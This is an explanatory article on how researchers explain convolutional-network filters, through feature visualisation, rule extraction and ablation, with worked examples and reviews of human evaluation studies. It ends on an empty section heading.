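# Explaining what convolutional networks learn: pictures of filters, logical rules and causal tests

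## Filters, and three ways to explain them

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that sorts images into categories. It takes the pixel values of a photograph, runs them through a long series of simple arithmetic steps and outputs a label such as "street" or "bedroom". Filters do most of that arithmetic. A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of numbers that the program slides across the image, or across the output of earlier filters, to measure how well each spot matches a pattern. A training procedure finds these numbers, and an ordinary network ends up with several thousand filters that no one designed or labelled.

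People have three main ways to find out what those filters do. They make pictures of what activates a filter, write the network's decisions as logical rules, or intervene on a filter and see what happens to the output.

### One filter, by hand

To the program, a black-and-white photograph is a grid of brightness values, say 0 for black and 1 for white. A 3×3 filter is nine numbers, its weights. The program lays the filter over a 3×3 patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. This filter picks out vertical edges:

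```
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
```

In a patch that goes from dark to light, the left column might be 0 and the right column 1. The left column then contributes nothing, the middle column has zero weights, and the right column contributes 1 three times, so the sum is 3. On the mirror image, the sum is −3. On a uniform patch of any brightness, the two outer columns cancel and the sum is 0.

The program then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The mirror-image edge now gives 0, exactly what a blank wall gives. The number that comes out at the end is the activation. In general, for weights *w*, input values *v* and a learned constant *b* called the bias (zero in this example),

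$$\text{activation} = \max\left(0,\; b + \sum_i w_i v_i\right)$$

The network slides the filter across the image and computes a response at each position. If every row of a small image is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the filter fits in three positions across, and each row of the output is 3, 3, 0. The response is 3 where the filter straddles the edge and 0 where it covers only white. This sliding is the convolution that gives the network its name, and the map of responses from one filter is called a channel. If the edge moves five pixels to the right in the image, the 3s move five places to the right in the channel.

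Activations come in degrees, which makes them ambiguous even here. An activation of 2 can come from a vertical edge with two-thirds of the full contrast, or from a full-contrast diagonal edge with rows 0 0 1, 0 1 1 and 1 1 1. Somebody who sees only the activation cannot tell which edge was in the image.

Using the same weights at every position also saves a lot of memory. The Stanford course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* give the figures for the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image classification. Its first layer applies 96 filters, each 11×11 pixels by 3 colours, at 55×55 positions. The layer needs 34,944 numbers, but would need more than 105 million if each position had its own weights.

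### Stacking the layers

A layer is a set of filters that slide over the same input, and the resulting stack of channels is the input to the next layer. Each filter covers the full depth of its input, so a 3×3 filter applied to a colour photograph, which has three channels (red, green and blue), has 27 weights. Filters deeper in a network usually read more channels and so have more weights. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG16, a plain stack of 13 convolutional layers that uses only 3×3 filters. VGG16 has 4,224 filters in all, and each one in its last layers reads 512 channels and has 4,608 weights.

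Those weights multiply the activations of other filters instead of brightness, so we can't tell what a filter detects by looking at its grid, as we could with the vertical-edge filter. A weight of 0.4 on channel 212 means little unless you know what channel 212 responds to, and the same problem recurs for every channel that feeds into 212. This is the main reason filters need explaining.

Depth also widens the part of the photograph on which a single activation depends, its receptive field. Two stacked 3×3 layers give a receptive field of 5×5 pixels, and three give 7×7. Networks speed up the growth by taking bigger steps. VGG16, for example, has max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each 2×2 block and so halve the width and height of every channel. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width *r* for any single chain of layers,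 where layer *l* has a window *k* pixels wide and moves *s* pixels at a time (its stride):

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i$$

This formula gives a receptive field 196 pixels wide at VGG16's last convolutional layer. The input is 224 pixels wide, so a filter there can respond to a whole bed or a whole house front. Whether it uses all 196 pixels depends on its weights.

Filters in later layers tend to respond to larger and more complicated things. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression from edges to textures, patterns and then parts of objects in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described this 22-layer network in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). It runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters side by side on the same input and stacks their output channels together.

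InceptionV1 is a good example of how filters lead to a label because its last step is simple. Its final convolutional stage outputs 1,024 channels, each a 7×7 map. The network averages each map down to one number, and a final classifying layer computes a score for every category as a weighted sum of those 1,024 averages. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The category with the highest score becomes the label. VGG16 computes its scores less directly, through two extra layers of 4,096 units each, in which every unit is connected to every output of the previous layer.

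ResNet-50 differs in another way that matters for explaining filters. To train much deeper networks, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, added shortcuts that carry the input of each small block of layers around the block and add it to the block's output, channel by channel. After the addition, a channel holds one filter's response plus whatever came in along the shortcut, so each channel corresponds only loosely to one filter. Partly for this reason, researchers talk about units, a deliberately broad term for whatever they are explaining. A unit can be a neuron (one position in one channel), a whole channel, or a direction (a weighted combination of channels).

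All these weights come from training on labelled photographs. The program compares its scores with the right label, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. Training VGG16 took 370,000 such steps. The usual training set is ImageNet, which in its standard version has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, mostly of objects and animals. Researchers who want scenes use Places, a collection of more than 10 million photographs of 434 kinds of location (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016). Its standard training set has about 1.8 million images covering 365 of these kinds. Training on either set adjusts the weights only to make the labels more accurate, so any match between a filter and something with an English name is a by-product.

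### Three questions about a filter

One way to explain a filter is to find the images that activate it most strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces this method to the 1950s, when the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular angle. For a filter, the easy version is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest activations, called dataset examples. These can be ambiguous. If the top photograph shows a bird on a branch, the filter may respond to the bird or to the branch. The alternative is to start from random pixels and adjust them step by step until the activation is high. This is called activation maximisation or feature visualisation.

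For the vertical-edge filter, the answer can be worked out by hand. With pixels between 0 and 1, the highest possible activation is 3, and any patch with a black left column and a white right column reaches it, whatever the middle column contains. So even this simple filter has many best images, and a picture of one of them includes a middle column that doesn't affect the response.

A logical rule states the conditions under which a network gives a particular output. For example, "if filter 40 is active and filter 112 is not, then street", where "active" means that the activation passes some threshold, is a rule for the output "street". An advantage of rules is that anyone can count their exceptions. In *POEM*, Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava (2022) built a tool that produces rules with named concepts, and tried it on a network that sorts photographs into bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms.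 One of the rules was "if bed then bedroom". The tool counted a bed only when the photograph contained one and a filter matched to beds was strongly active over that part of the image. This happened in 19% of the photographs, and in 99% of those the network's output was "bedroom".

To find out what would change if a filter were silent, researchers set its output to zero, run the same photographs through the network again and compare the labels. This is called an ablation, and it is one kind of intervention. Some researchers go further and write the whole network down as a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each quantity in terms of its direct causes. Networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well because a researcher can rerun the program on the same photograph with one number changed and everything upstream of it identical, which Hubel and Wiesel could not do with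 the cat.

The three explanations can lead to different conclusions about the same filter. Suppose a tiny network has two filters, the vertical-edge filter A and some other filter B, and outputs "street" whenever 0.1 × A + 2 × B is above 4. On a typical street photograph both activations are 3, so the score is 6.3. The picture for A correctly shows a vertical edge. The rule "if A is active, then street" may hold for nearly every photograph in the collection, because the photographs with strong vertical edges are mostly of streets full of buildings. But silencing A only lowers the score to 6.0, which leaves the label unchanged, while silencing B lowers it to 0.3. Someone who had only the picture and the rule could reasonably but wrongly conclude that A matters to how the network identifies streets.

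In real networks, the same doubt applies to rules like "if bed then bedroom". Dadvar and colleagues argue that their check on where the filter is active guards against mere coincidence between beds and bedrooms. The check helps because it ties the rule to something inside the network, but they did not remove the bed filter and test whether the network could still recognize bedrooms.

All three questions concern the network's behaviour over many images. Researchers usually explain a single decision with a saliency map, which marks the pixels of one photograph that most affected the output. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the research article behind Google's announcement, treats this as a separate line of research called "attribution".

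### Why pictures were not enough

By the late 2010s researchers had become good at making pictures of filters, but not everyone was impressed. In *Deep Learning*, a widely circulated essay listing ten complaints about the field, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) wrote that a network's developers can identify its parameters only by their position, as the activity of a numbered node in a numbered layer, whereas an ordinary programmer would have variables with meaningful names. He granted that there had been progress in visualising single nodes, but thought that networks as a whole remained "something of a black box".

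He allowed that this might not matter at all if a system is robust and self-contained. He thought it could become crucial once people build the network into something larger and have to debug it, and he named medical diagnosis and financial trading as areas where users might like to know how a decision came about. This complaint is easy to confuse with another of his, that deep learning has no inherent way to tell causation from correlation. That one concerns what a network learns about the world. Even if a network has learned only correlations, its parts still cause its outputs, so ablation works on it just as well.

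Debugging is probably the clearest case for wanting more than pictures. Another rule from the room-sorting network linked tiles to kitchens, and it failed for 14% of the photographs with tiles. A user can pull up those photographs and check whether they are bedrooms with tiled floors, mislabelled images, or cases that are hard for the network. Each needs a different fix, and a picture of the tile filter would not show which explanation is right.

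In medicine the worry is more often about causes. Doctors tend to photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, so a network trained on their photos can learn a filter for rulers. A dermatologist who finds such a filter needs to know whether the diagnosis depends on it, and can test this by silencing the filter or covering the ruler and seeing if the diagnosis changes.

Auditors need explanations they can check against cases and hold a company to, which favours rules. Dadvar and colleagues mention that European law requires explanations of algorithmic decisions, and they consider the lack of explanations a barrier to adoption in healthcare. The demand has continued with newer networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review mostly of language models, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) list healthcare, law and autonomous driving as fields where opacity is a particular problem.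 They object to saliency maps for the same reason that critics object to pictures of filters, which is that a map can show which inputs the output is sensitive to without showing how the network computes that output.

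## Making a picture of what a filter responds to

The quickest way to picture a filter is to plot its weights. This works well in the first layer, where each weight multiplies a red, green or blue pixel value and so corresponds to a colour. Researchers rescale the 147 weights of a 7×7 first-layer filter so that zero becomes mid-grey, then print them as a tile of 7×7 coloured pixels. The vertical-edge filter appears as a dark column, a grey column and a bright column.

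A plot of a first-layer filter also shows the input that the filter responds to most strongly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that a first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels. Among inputs of the same norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values), the one proportional to the filter therefore gives the highest sum. In a university lecture, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) show the first-layer filters of four well-known networks. Each network has 64 of these filters, measuring 7×7 or 11×11 pixels, few enough to take in at a glance. Plots like these mostly show edges at various angles and blobs of colour.

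Pictures of filters can help with network design. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2014) examined the first two layers of the network that won ImageNet in 2012. The first-layer filters detected very coarse or very fine patterns, with little in between, and the second layer had artefacts caused by the first layer's four-pixel stride. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and halved the stride. The share of images whose correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.2% to 16.5%.

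Plotting the weights directly doesn't work for deeper layers, because a filter that reads 512 channels would need a tile with 512 colours. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) works around this by compressing the input channels to three and printing those as red, green and blue. The resulting image can reveal orderly spatial patterns in the weights, but it does not show what the weights detect. Erhan and colleagues also tried drawing a higher unit as a weighted sum of the earlier filters with the strongest connections to it. This method skips the nonlinear step between layers, and the researcher has to decide how many filters to include, which Erhan and colleagues set at 100 by eye.

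### Collecting dataset examples

Researchers can use dataset examples to see what a channel responds to without inspecting its weights. They usually keep the nine or so photographs that activate the channel most strongly. It helps to crop each photograph to the receptive field of the strongest response, so that the reader sees only pixels that could have affected that response.

Zeiler and Fergus found a fifth-layer channel for which the nine crops that activated it most seemed to have little in common. To see what the channel was responding to, they ran the network backwards from a single activation. They set every other activation in the layer to zero, undid the max-pooling by putting each value back where the maximum had been, applied a ReLU, and then applied the same filters flipped. Repeating the last three steps down to the pixels gives a sketch of the parts of the photograph that produced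 the response. For this channel, the sketches showed the grass behind the objects. To check the sketches more generally, they covered parts of a photograph with a grey square. A channel's activity dropped sharply when the square hid the structure in its sketch.

Showing only the top nine images creates a different problem, because all nine may show the same one of several things that activate the channel. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that displays every channel live while the user moves objects in front of a webcam. One channel's top nine images were all dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket in a test image. Sampling photographs at every level of activation can help, but a researcher still has to work out what the photographs have in common.

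### Synthesising an image

The third method, activation maximisation, needs no photographs. At each step the program changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation fastest. Erhan and colleagues introduced it on small networks that had learned from handwritten digits and from patches of natural images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to convolutional classifiers. In symbols, with *a*(*x*) for the activation that image *x* produces, *R*(*x*) for a penalty on unwanted images and *λ* for its strength,

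$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

The penalty is the regulariser. Without it, a single step is

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

where *η* is the step size.

The gradient is how much the response rises per unit of change in each pixel. For the vertical-edge filter, it is just the grid of weights. If every pixel in the patch starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, each step darkens the left column by 0.1, brightens the right column by 0.1 and raises the sum by 0.6. After five steps the left column is black, the right column is white and the sum is 3, the maximum. The middle column does not change, so if the patch had started as random noise, that column would still hold the noise.

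If the sum for the starting patch is negative, the ReLU outputs 0, and small changes to the pixels leave it at 0. The gradient is then zero, so gradient ascent cannot start. Erhan and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by maximising the sum itself, before the nonlinear step.

The researcher also has to choose what to maximise. *Feature Visualization* lists several options, including a single neuron, a whole channel and the score for a category. A neuron objective produces one pattern at one place. A channel objective, used for most of the published InceptionV1 pictures, adds up the responses at all positions, which favours repeated patterns. In an image three pixels high and twelve wide, for example, the edge filter fits in ten positions. One edge down the middle gives a response of 3 at two positions, for a total of 6. Alternating dark and bright stripes, each two pixels wide, give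 3 at six positions, for a total of 18. Every dark-to-bright edge adds to the total, and the ReLU sets the negative responses at bright-to-dark edges to zero. The best image for the channel is therefore striped, even though the filter detects single edges. Repetition in a channel picture may be weak evidence of what the unit detects.

A picture of a category can be made by maximising either its raw score or its softmax probability. Often the easiest way to raise the probability is to lower the other categories' scores. *Feature Visualization* reports better-looking pictures from raw scores. Nguyen and colleagues argue for the softmax, because maximising the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to produce an image that also strongly activates "impala", a similar antelope. Maximising the probability shows what distinguishes a category from similar ones, while the raw score is probably better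 for seeing everything that counts towards the category.

### Why the plain method gives noise

In a real network, plain gradient ascent produces unrecognisable images. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a network labels "bell pepper" and that strongly activates the bell pepper output, but it looks like coloured static to a person. The static has high frequencies, meaning that brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next.

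Researchers have several partial explanations. One is that the network is close to linear over small changes, so a nudge too small to see, applied to each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224×224 colour image, can add up to a large change in activation. The pooling layers may add to this. When the program passes the gradient back through a 2×2 max-pooling block, the largest of the four inputs gets all of it. Convolutions that move more than one pixel at a time cause similar unevenness. *Feature Visualization* shows the resulting checkerboards in the gradient, and each step of ascent adds them to the image.

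Yosinski and colleagues offer another, tentative hypothesis for why the gradient favors fine detail. In the first layer of networks like theirs, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90 on ImageNet photographs, while the five for the finest patterns averaged 5.4. A second-layer unit that combines both kinds would generally need larger weights on the fine filters for them to have much effect. The gradient passes back through those same weights, so it changes fine detail more.

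The method is working correctly when it produces static, because the unit does respond to it, often more strongly than to any photograph. But such images never occur in use, and people can't learn much from looking at them. Every remedy therefore gives up some activation to produce an image that people can read, and adds an assumption about what images should look like.

### Remedies

The oldest remedies penalise the noise directly. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and subtracts the result from the objective. Blurring the image every few steps has a similar effect. Both also weaken real edges, which are high-frequency too. Yosinski and colleagues combined a blur with L2 decay, which shrinks every pixel slightly towards the dataset average, and with two kinds of clipping, which reset pixels that are faint or contribute little. They generated images with 300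 random combinations of settings, reviewed them and kept the four that worked best together. The images were far more recognisable than earlier ones, but the settings had been chosen for recognisability. Tuning this way would tend to hide a unit's response to something that has no name.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step. Static that depends on exact pixel alignment stops raising the filter's response after a shift of one pixel, so the ascent no longer builds it up. This remedy also distorts the picture. Suppose the program shifts a strip of pixels under the vertical-edge filter by −1, 0 or 1 positions at random. Averaged over the three shifts, each row of weights becomes −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, divided by three, so the picture shows an edge five pixels wide although the filter covers only three.

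Optimising in Fourier space means adjusting the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of these patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes, and photographs have most of their energy in the broad ones. The program therefore rescales the strengths so that every frequency would have equal energy in a typical photograph. A step of a given size then changes the broad waves most. *Feature Visualization* treats colours in a similar way, because red, green and blue values rise and fall together in photographs.

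A change of coordinates alters the path the optimization takes, and therefore the image it has reached when the researcher stops, but not which image has the highest activation. The InceptionV1 pictures come from 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%. The activation keeps rising if the program runs longer, so these pictures are not strictly maxima.

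This recipe is still widely used. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies it to directions in a layer that stand for concepts such as "boat", after noting that plain ascent often gives high-frequency artefacts. *SALVE* (2025) uses an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) studies TRIBE v2, a model of responses in the human brain, and starts the optimisation at 64×64 pixels before moving up to 256×256. For a region that responds to faces, this made the region's activation 13.3 times the average of the other regions, against 3.6 times when the optimisation started at full size. Using greyscale also helped, since colour triples the number of values that the ascent can exploit.

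The strongest remedy is a learned prior, a second network that has learned what photographs look like. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The program searches over those numbers instead of the pixels, so it can produce only images that the generator can make. These pictures are by far the most lifelike, but it's hard to know whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generator.

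The 3×3 filter's weights are zero in the middle column, so that column of the picture shows what each remedy adds. The results below are for pixels between 0 and 1 and a weak penalty.

| Regulariser | Middle column of the picture |
|---|---|
| None | Whatever the starting image had |
| Penalty on squared distance from black | Black |
| Penalty on squared distance from mid-grey | Mid-grey |
| Penalty on squared differences between neighbours | Mid-grey, halfway between its neighbours |
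| Generator that has learned from photographs | Whatever usually lies between dark and bright in photographs |

A reader could look at these pictures and describe the filter as a detector of sharp edges or of gradual shading, but the sharpness or shading comes from the penalty. A heavier penalty also lowers the activation. With the penalty on neighbouring differences at strength 2, the best patch has only half the contrast and the response falls from 3 to 1.5. In a deep network, nobody knows which parts of the picture are set by the penalty, as the middle column is here.

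### Several pictures for one unit

Erhan and colleagues started the ascent from nine different random images and found, to their surprise, that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. They took this as a sign that a unit has one dominant best input, which a single picture can describe well. Their networks were small, with three hidden layers. Later work on larger networks also finds that different starts often lead to similar images, but a unit in these networks can respond to several things even when most runs produce similar images.

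To find other patterns that activate a unit, *Feature Visualization* optimises several images together and adds a diversity term to the objective. For each image, the program measures how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active in the same places. The resulting table describes the image's style. The diversity term penalises similarity between the tables, which pushes the images to activate the unit in different ways.

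Unit 143 in the layer mixed4a shows why this matters. The pictures made with the diversity term all have a fur texture, but some have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards. The dataset examples also fit a response to fur texture, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture are close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. The single picture made without the diversity term has eyes and only downward-curving edges, so a viewer could reasonably conclude that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads.

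The spoon is probably the best evidence in that example, since it comes from outside the optimisation. The diversity term can force in unrelated details to make images differ, and *Feature Visualization* gives eyes as an example. It may also split things up unnaturally. For a unit that responds to balls, the pictures show several types of ball but don't cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. Some units respond to things as unlike as cat faces and car bodies, which no single description covers.

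### From edges to objects in InceptionV1

Pictures of filters throughout a network show a progression from edges to objects. In InceptionV1, filters in the first layer respond to edges and colour contrasts. Textures are prominent by mixed3a and more elaborate patterns by mixed4a. Parts of objects appear in mixed4b and mixed4c, and whole objects in mixed4d and mixed4e. *Feature Visualization* includes an appendix with a picture for every channel, so readers can check whether the article shows only the best-looking examples.

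Zeiler and Fergus had found a similar order in a different network using real photographs. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh and to text, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to entire objects such as keyboards and dogs. The two methods have very different weaknesses, so their agreement is good reason to believe the overall pattern. But part of the pattern is guaranteed, because an early unit has a receptive field of a few pixels and could not respond to a whole dog whatever its weights.

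ImageNet has no label for faces, but Yosinski and colleagues found a fifth-layer channel that responds to the faces of people, cats and lions, even when their size, pose and lighting change. They suppose that the network learned to detect faces because doing so helps it choose among the labels it was trained on.

### Newer and deeper networks

The 2017 recipe worked on InceptionV1 and, with a dozen or so transformations, on VGG, but it does badly on many later networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They used a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches. They made ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories and averaged the pictures' frequency spectra. The pictures had much more energy in the fine frequencies than photographs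 do, while pictures made from older networks such as VGG did not. The Fourier recipe favours broad waves, but in a deep enough network the ascent overcomes this bias.

Their method, MACO, removes that choice. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is where its crests fall. MACO fixes all the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases. Objects can still take shape because people recognise them mostly from phase. The only other remedies needed are random crops and a little added noise. The drawback is that every picture has the frequency mix of an average photograph, whether the unit responds to smooth sky or to chicken wire.

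MACO also produces a transparency map. It keeps a running average of the gradient at each pixel during the ascent, then fades out the pixels where the average is small. For the 3×3 filter, the gradient in the middle column is always zero, so the map would make that column transparent, correctly showing that it has no effect on the filter's response.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximising a unit's activation. It collects reference images, such as photographs of a category or the patches that activate a unit most, and records the distribution of activations in each channel of a few layers. It then adjusts a new image until the image's activations have the same distribution. This discourages the barcode effect, because a repeated motif gives a channel far more high activations than real photographs do. However, the reference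 images also contain irrelevant material. For a unit that responds to birds' beaks, they will include a lot of grass. VITAL therefore weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response.

The results were easier to understand than those of older methods, both on visual inspection and in a study with human participants. A category picture takes about 40 seconds to make, and one for an inner unit takes two to three minutes. But because the pictures are built to resemble reference images, they are unlikely to show a response to something missing from those images, like the flowers in the webcam example. Revealing such responses is one of the main advantages of synthesis.

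Researchers have also applied the method to image generators. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises units inside a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. It optimises the model's compressed version of an image at one chosen step, then decodes the result into pixels.

### Sampling instead of maximising

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that an image optimised to be the best example of what a filter responds to is unrepresentative. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur and gives a poor idea of what the coin does. Top dataset examples have a different bias. Most examples above a cut-off lie only just above it, and moving the cut-off slightly can replace many of them.

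They propose to explain a unit by a whole distribution of images. Let *p* be the distribution of natural images and *s*(*x*) the unit's activation. Among all distributions *q* whose average activation reaches a target *m*, they choose the one closest to *p*:

$$\min_{q}\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\quad \text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{q}[s(x)] \ge m, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

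The KL divergence measures how far *q* strays from *p*. The solution is

$$q(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Every natural image keeps some probability, and images that activate the unit strongly get more. The number *β* sets how much more, and a higher target *m* requires a higher *β*.

For the vertical-edge filter, let *s* be the sum before the ReLU, and suppose that in *p* every pixel is independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With *β* at 5, pixels average about 0.2 in the left column and about 0.8 in the right, and the mean sum is about 1.8. The middle column keeps its original distribution. Across a dozen samples, a viewer can see that the sides change little while the middle varies freely, which shows that the middle doesn't affect the sum. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to have similar values, so the middle column would vary less there and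 this would be harder to see.

Nobody can write down *p* for photographs, so a diffusion model trained on ImageNet stands in for it. At each step of noise removal, the program estimates the finished image, computes the unit's activation on that estimate and nudges the image along the gradient. This procedure, called EnergyDPS, only approximates the formula, because the exact nudge depends on a quantity that nobody knows how to compute.

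EnergyDPS was tested against MACO on a large convolutional network from the DINOv3 family. The test used 100 directions, picked at random from those found by a relative of the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active directions out of many. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four images, without knowing which method had made them, and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept. The people gave EnergyDPS about 2.9 on average and MACO about 2. All four rated EnergyDPS higher, but by very different margins. One gave it 2.90 against 2.77 for MACO, and another gave it 3.57 against 1.02. These ratings measure how clear a concept looks, but not whether it is the right one for that direction.

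EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image on a high-end Nvidia chip, and MACO took 48. Searching ImageNet for the top examples took 4,252 seconds, but one search can cover many units at once.

The samples can also show what a unit responds to at different levels of activation. For one unit, images with low activation had green surfaces and painted lines, as on a tennis court. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings began to vary. The top dataset examples alone would have suggested that the unit was a ball detector.

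The method depends heavily on its diffusion model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, a standard score for image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They acknowledge that a prior of natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss evidence that the network uses but that doesn't resemble anything in a photograph. A unit that responds mainly to fine static could therefore appear to respond to something ordinary.

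## Testing whether the picture explains the filter

The main argument for synthesising pictures instead of collecting photographs is that optimisation, according to *Feature Visualization*, "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so an eye detector and a face detector could have the same top nine photographs. Gradient ascent changes only the pixels that raise the activation, so if it produces eyes with no face around them, the unit presumably responds to eyes. Researchers still rely on this argument. For example, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses synthesised pictures to isolate what causes a unit to activate.

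By construction, the pixels in a picture of a filter cause the unit's high activation on that picture, apart from whatever the regulariser added. But this doesn't show which parts of an ordinary photograph cause the filter's response, which is what people who look at these pictures usually want to know.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that researchers rarely test claims of this kind. They advised readers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels, because a striking image can give viewers a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the network. They also wanted claims to make predictions that could turn out wrong. If the causal claim is right, people who have seen a unit's picture should be able to predict how its activation changes when someone covers part of a photograph.

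### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that prediction on InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square hidden under a flat colour. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants saw both copies next to nine reference images for the channel and chose the copy they thought activated the channel more. The instructions described a machine that "favoured" some images over others, so participants didn't need to know what a channel was.

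In total, 323 crowd workers and the two lead researchers completed more than 12,000 trials. Each worker saw only one kind of reference image. People were right 68% of the time with synthetic pictures and 60% with no reference images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 66% to 67% of the time with photographs that strongly activated the channel and with two other kinds of reference. Each figure had a margin of three or four points, so the synthetic pictures had no detectable advantage over photographs.

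People did better than chance without any references because the photographs contain clues. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object gets 63%, and so does always choosing the copy in which it hides the less varied patch of pixels. Neither rule uses information about the channel. The synthetic pictures therefore improved on these simple rules by about five points.

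This is weak support for the causal claim, but the test may not be sensitive enough to refute it. One kind of reference showed photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most to the channel. That is close to giving people the answer, yet they did no better than with ordinary photographs. Perhaps many channels respond to things that nobody can recognise from nine images of any kind. The squares are also large, at about a sixth of a 224×224 image. A square that size can hide a dog's eye and most of its face together, so the test could easily miss the distinction that the eye example depends on. The researchers acknowledge that the squares' fixed size and shape limit precision, and they tested only a small sample of channels in one network.

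People's accuracy also varied a lot between channels. They did well on one that responded to something yellow and black, which was easy to see in both the references and the test photographs. On most channels they were close to chance or just above it, and on one they were clearly below it. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

### Choosing between two photographs

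Judging which of two photographs activates a channel more is easier. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used this task, also on InceptionV1, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants compared a photograph from those that activated the channel most with one from those that activated it least. For reference, they saw nine images with very high activation and nine with very low activation, either all synthetic or all photographs.

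Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, which the researchers included only as a baseline. People were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ordering. People who had worked with convolutional networks did no better than people who hadn't. Scores were slightly but not significantly higher for channels the researchers had picked for their clear pictures than for random ones. This is some evidence that published pictures aren't much more helpful than typical ones.

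Photographs might seem to have an unfair advantage as references, since the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations of a network are mainly about how it behaves on natural images. This is a good reply for explaining what a filter does in normal use, but a weaker one for explaining how it would respond to images unlike any in the dataset. The experiment did not test such images, and synthesis ought to help most with them.

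A later control experiment shows that the scores are too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ran the same kind of task but replaced the highly activating references with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the unit. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, apparently because the weakly activating references let them rule out one of the two options. For example, someone can answer correctly by knowing that the unit doesn't respond to corn, without knowing what it does respond to.

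Elimination probably doesn't overturn the comparison between photographs and synthetic pictures. Borowski and colleagues also showed some people a single strongly activating image with no weakly activating ones, which leaves much less room for elimination, and people still did better with photographs (73%) than with synthetic pictures (65%). But because people could eliminate options, 82% overstates how well they understood the channels.

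### Larger and newer networks

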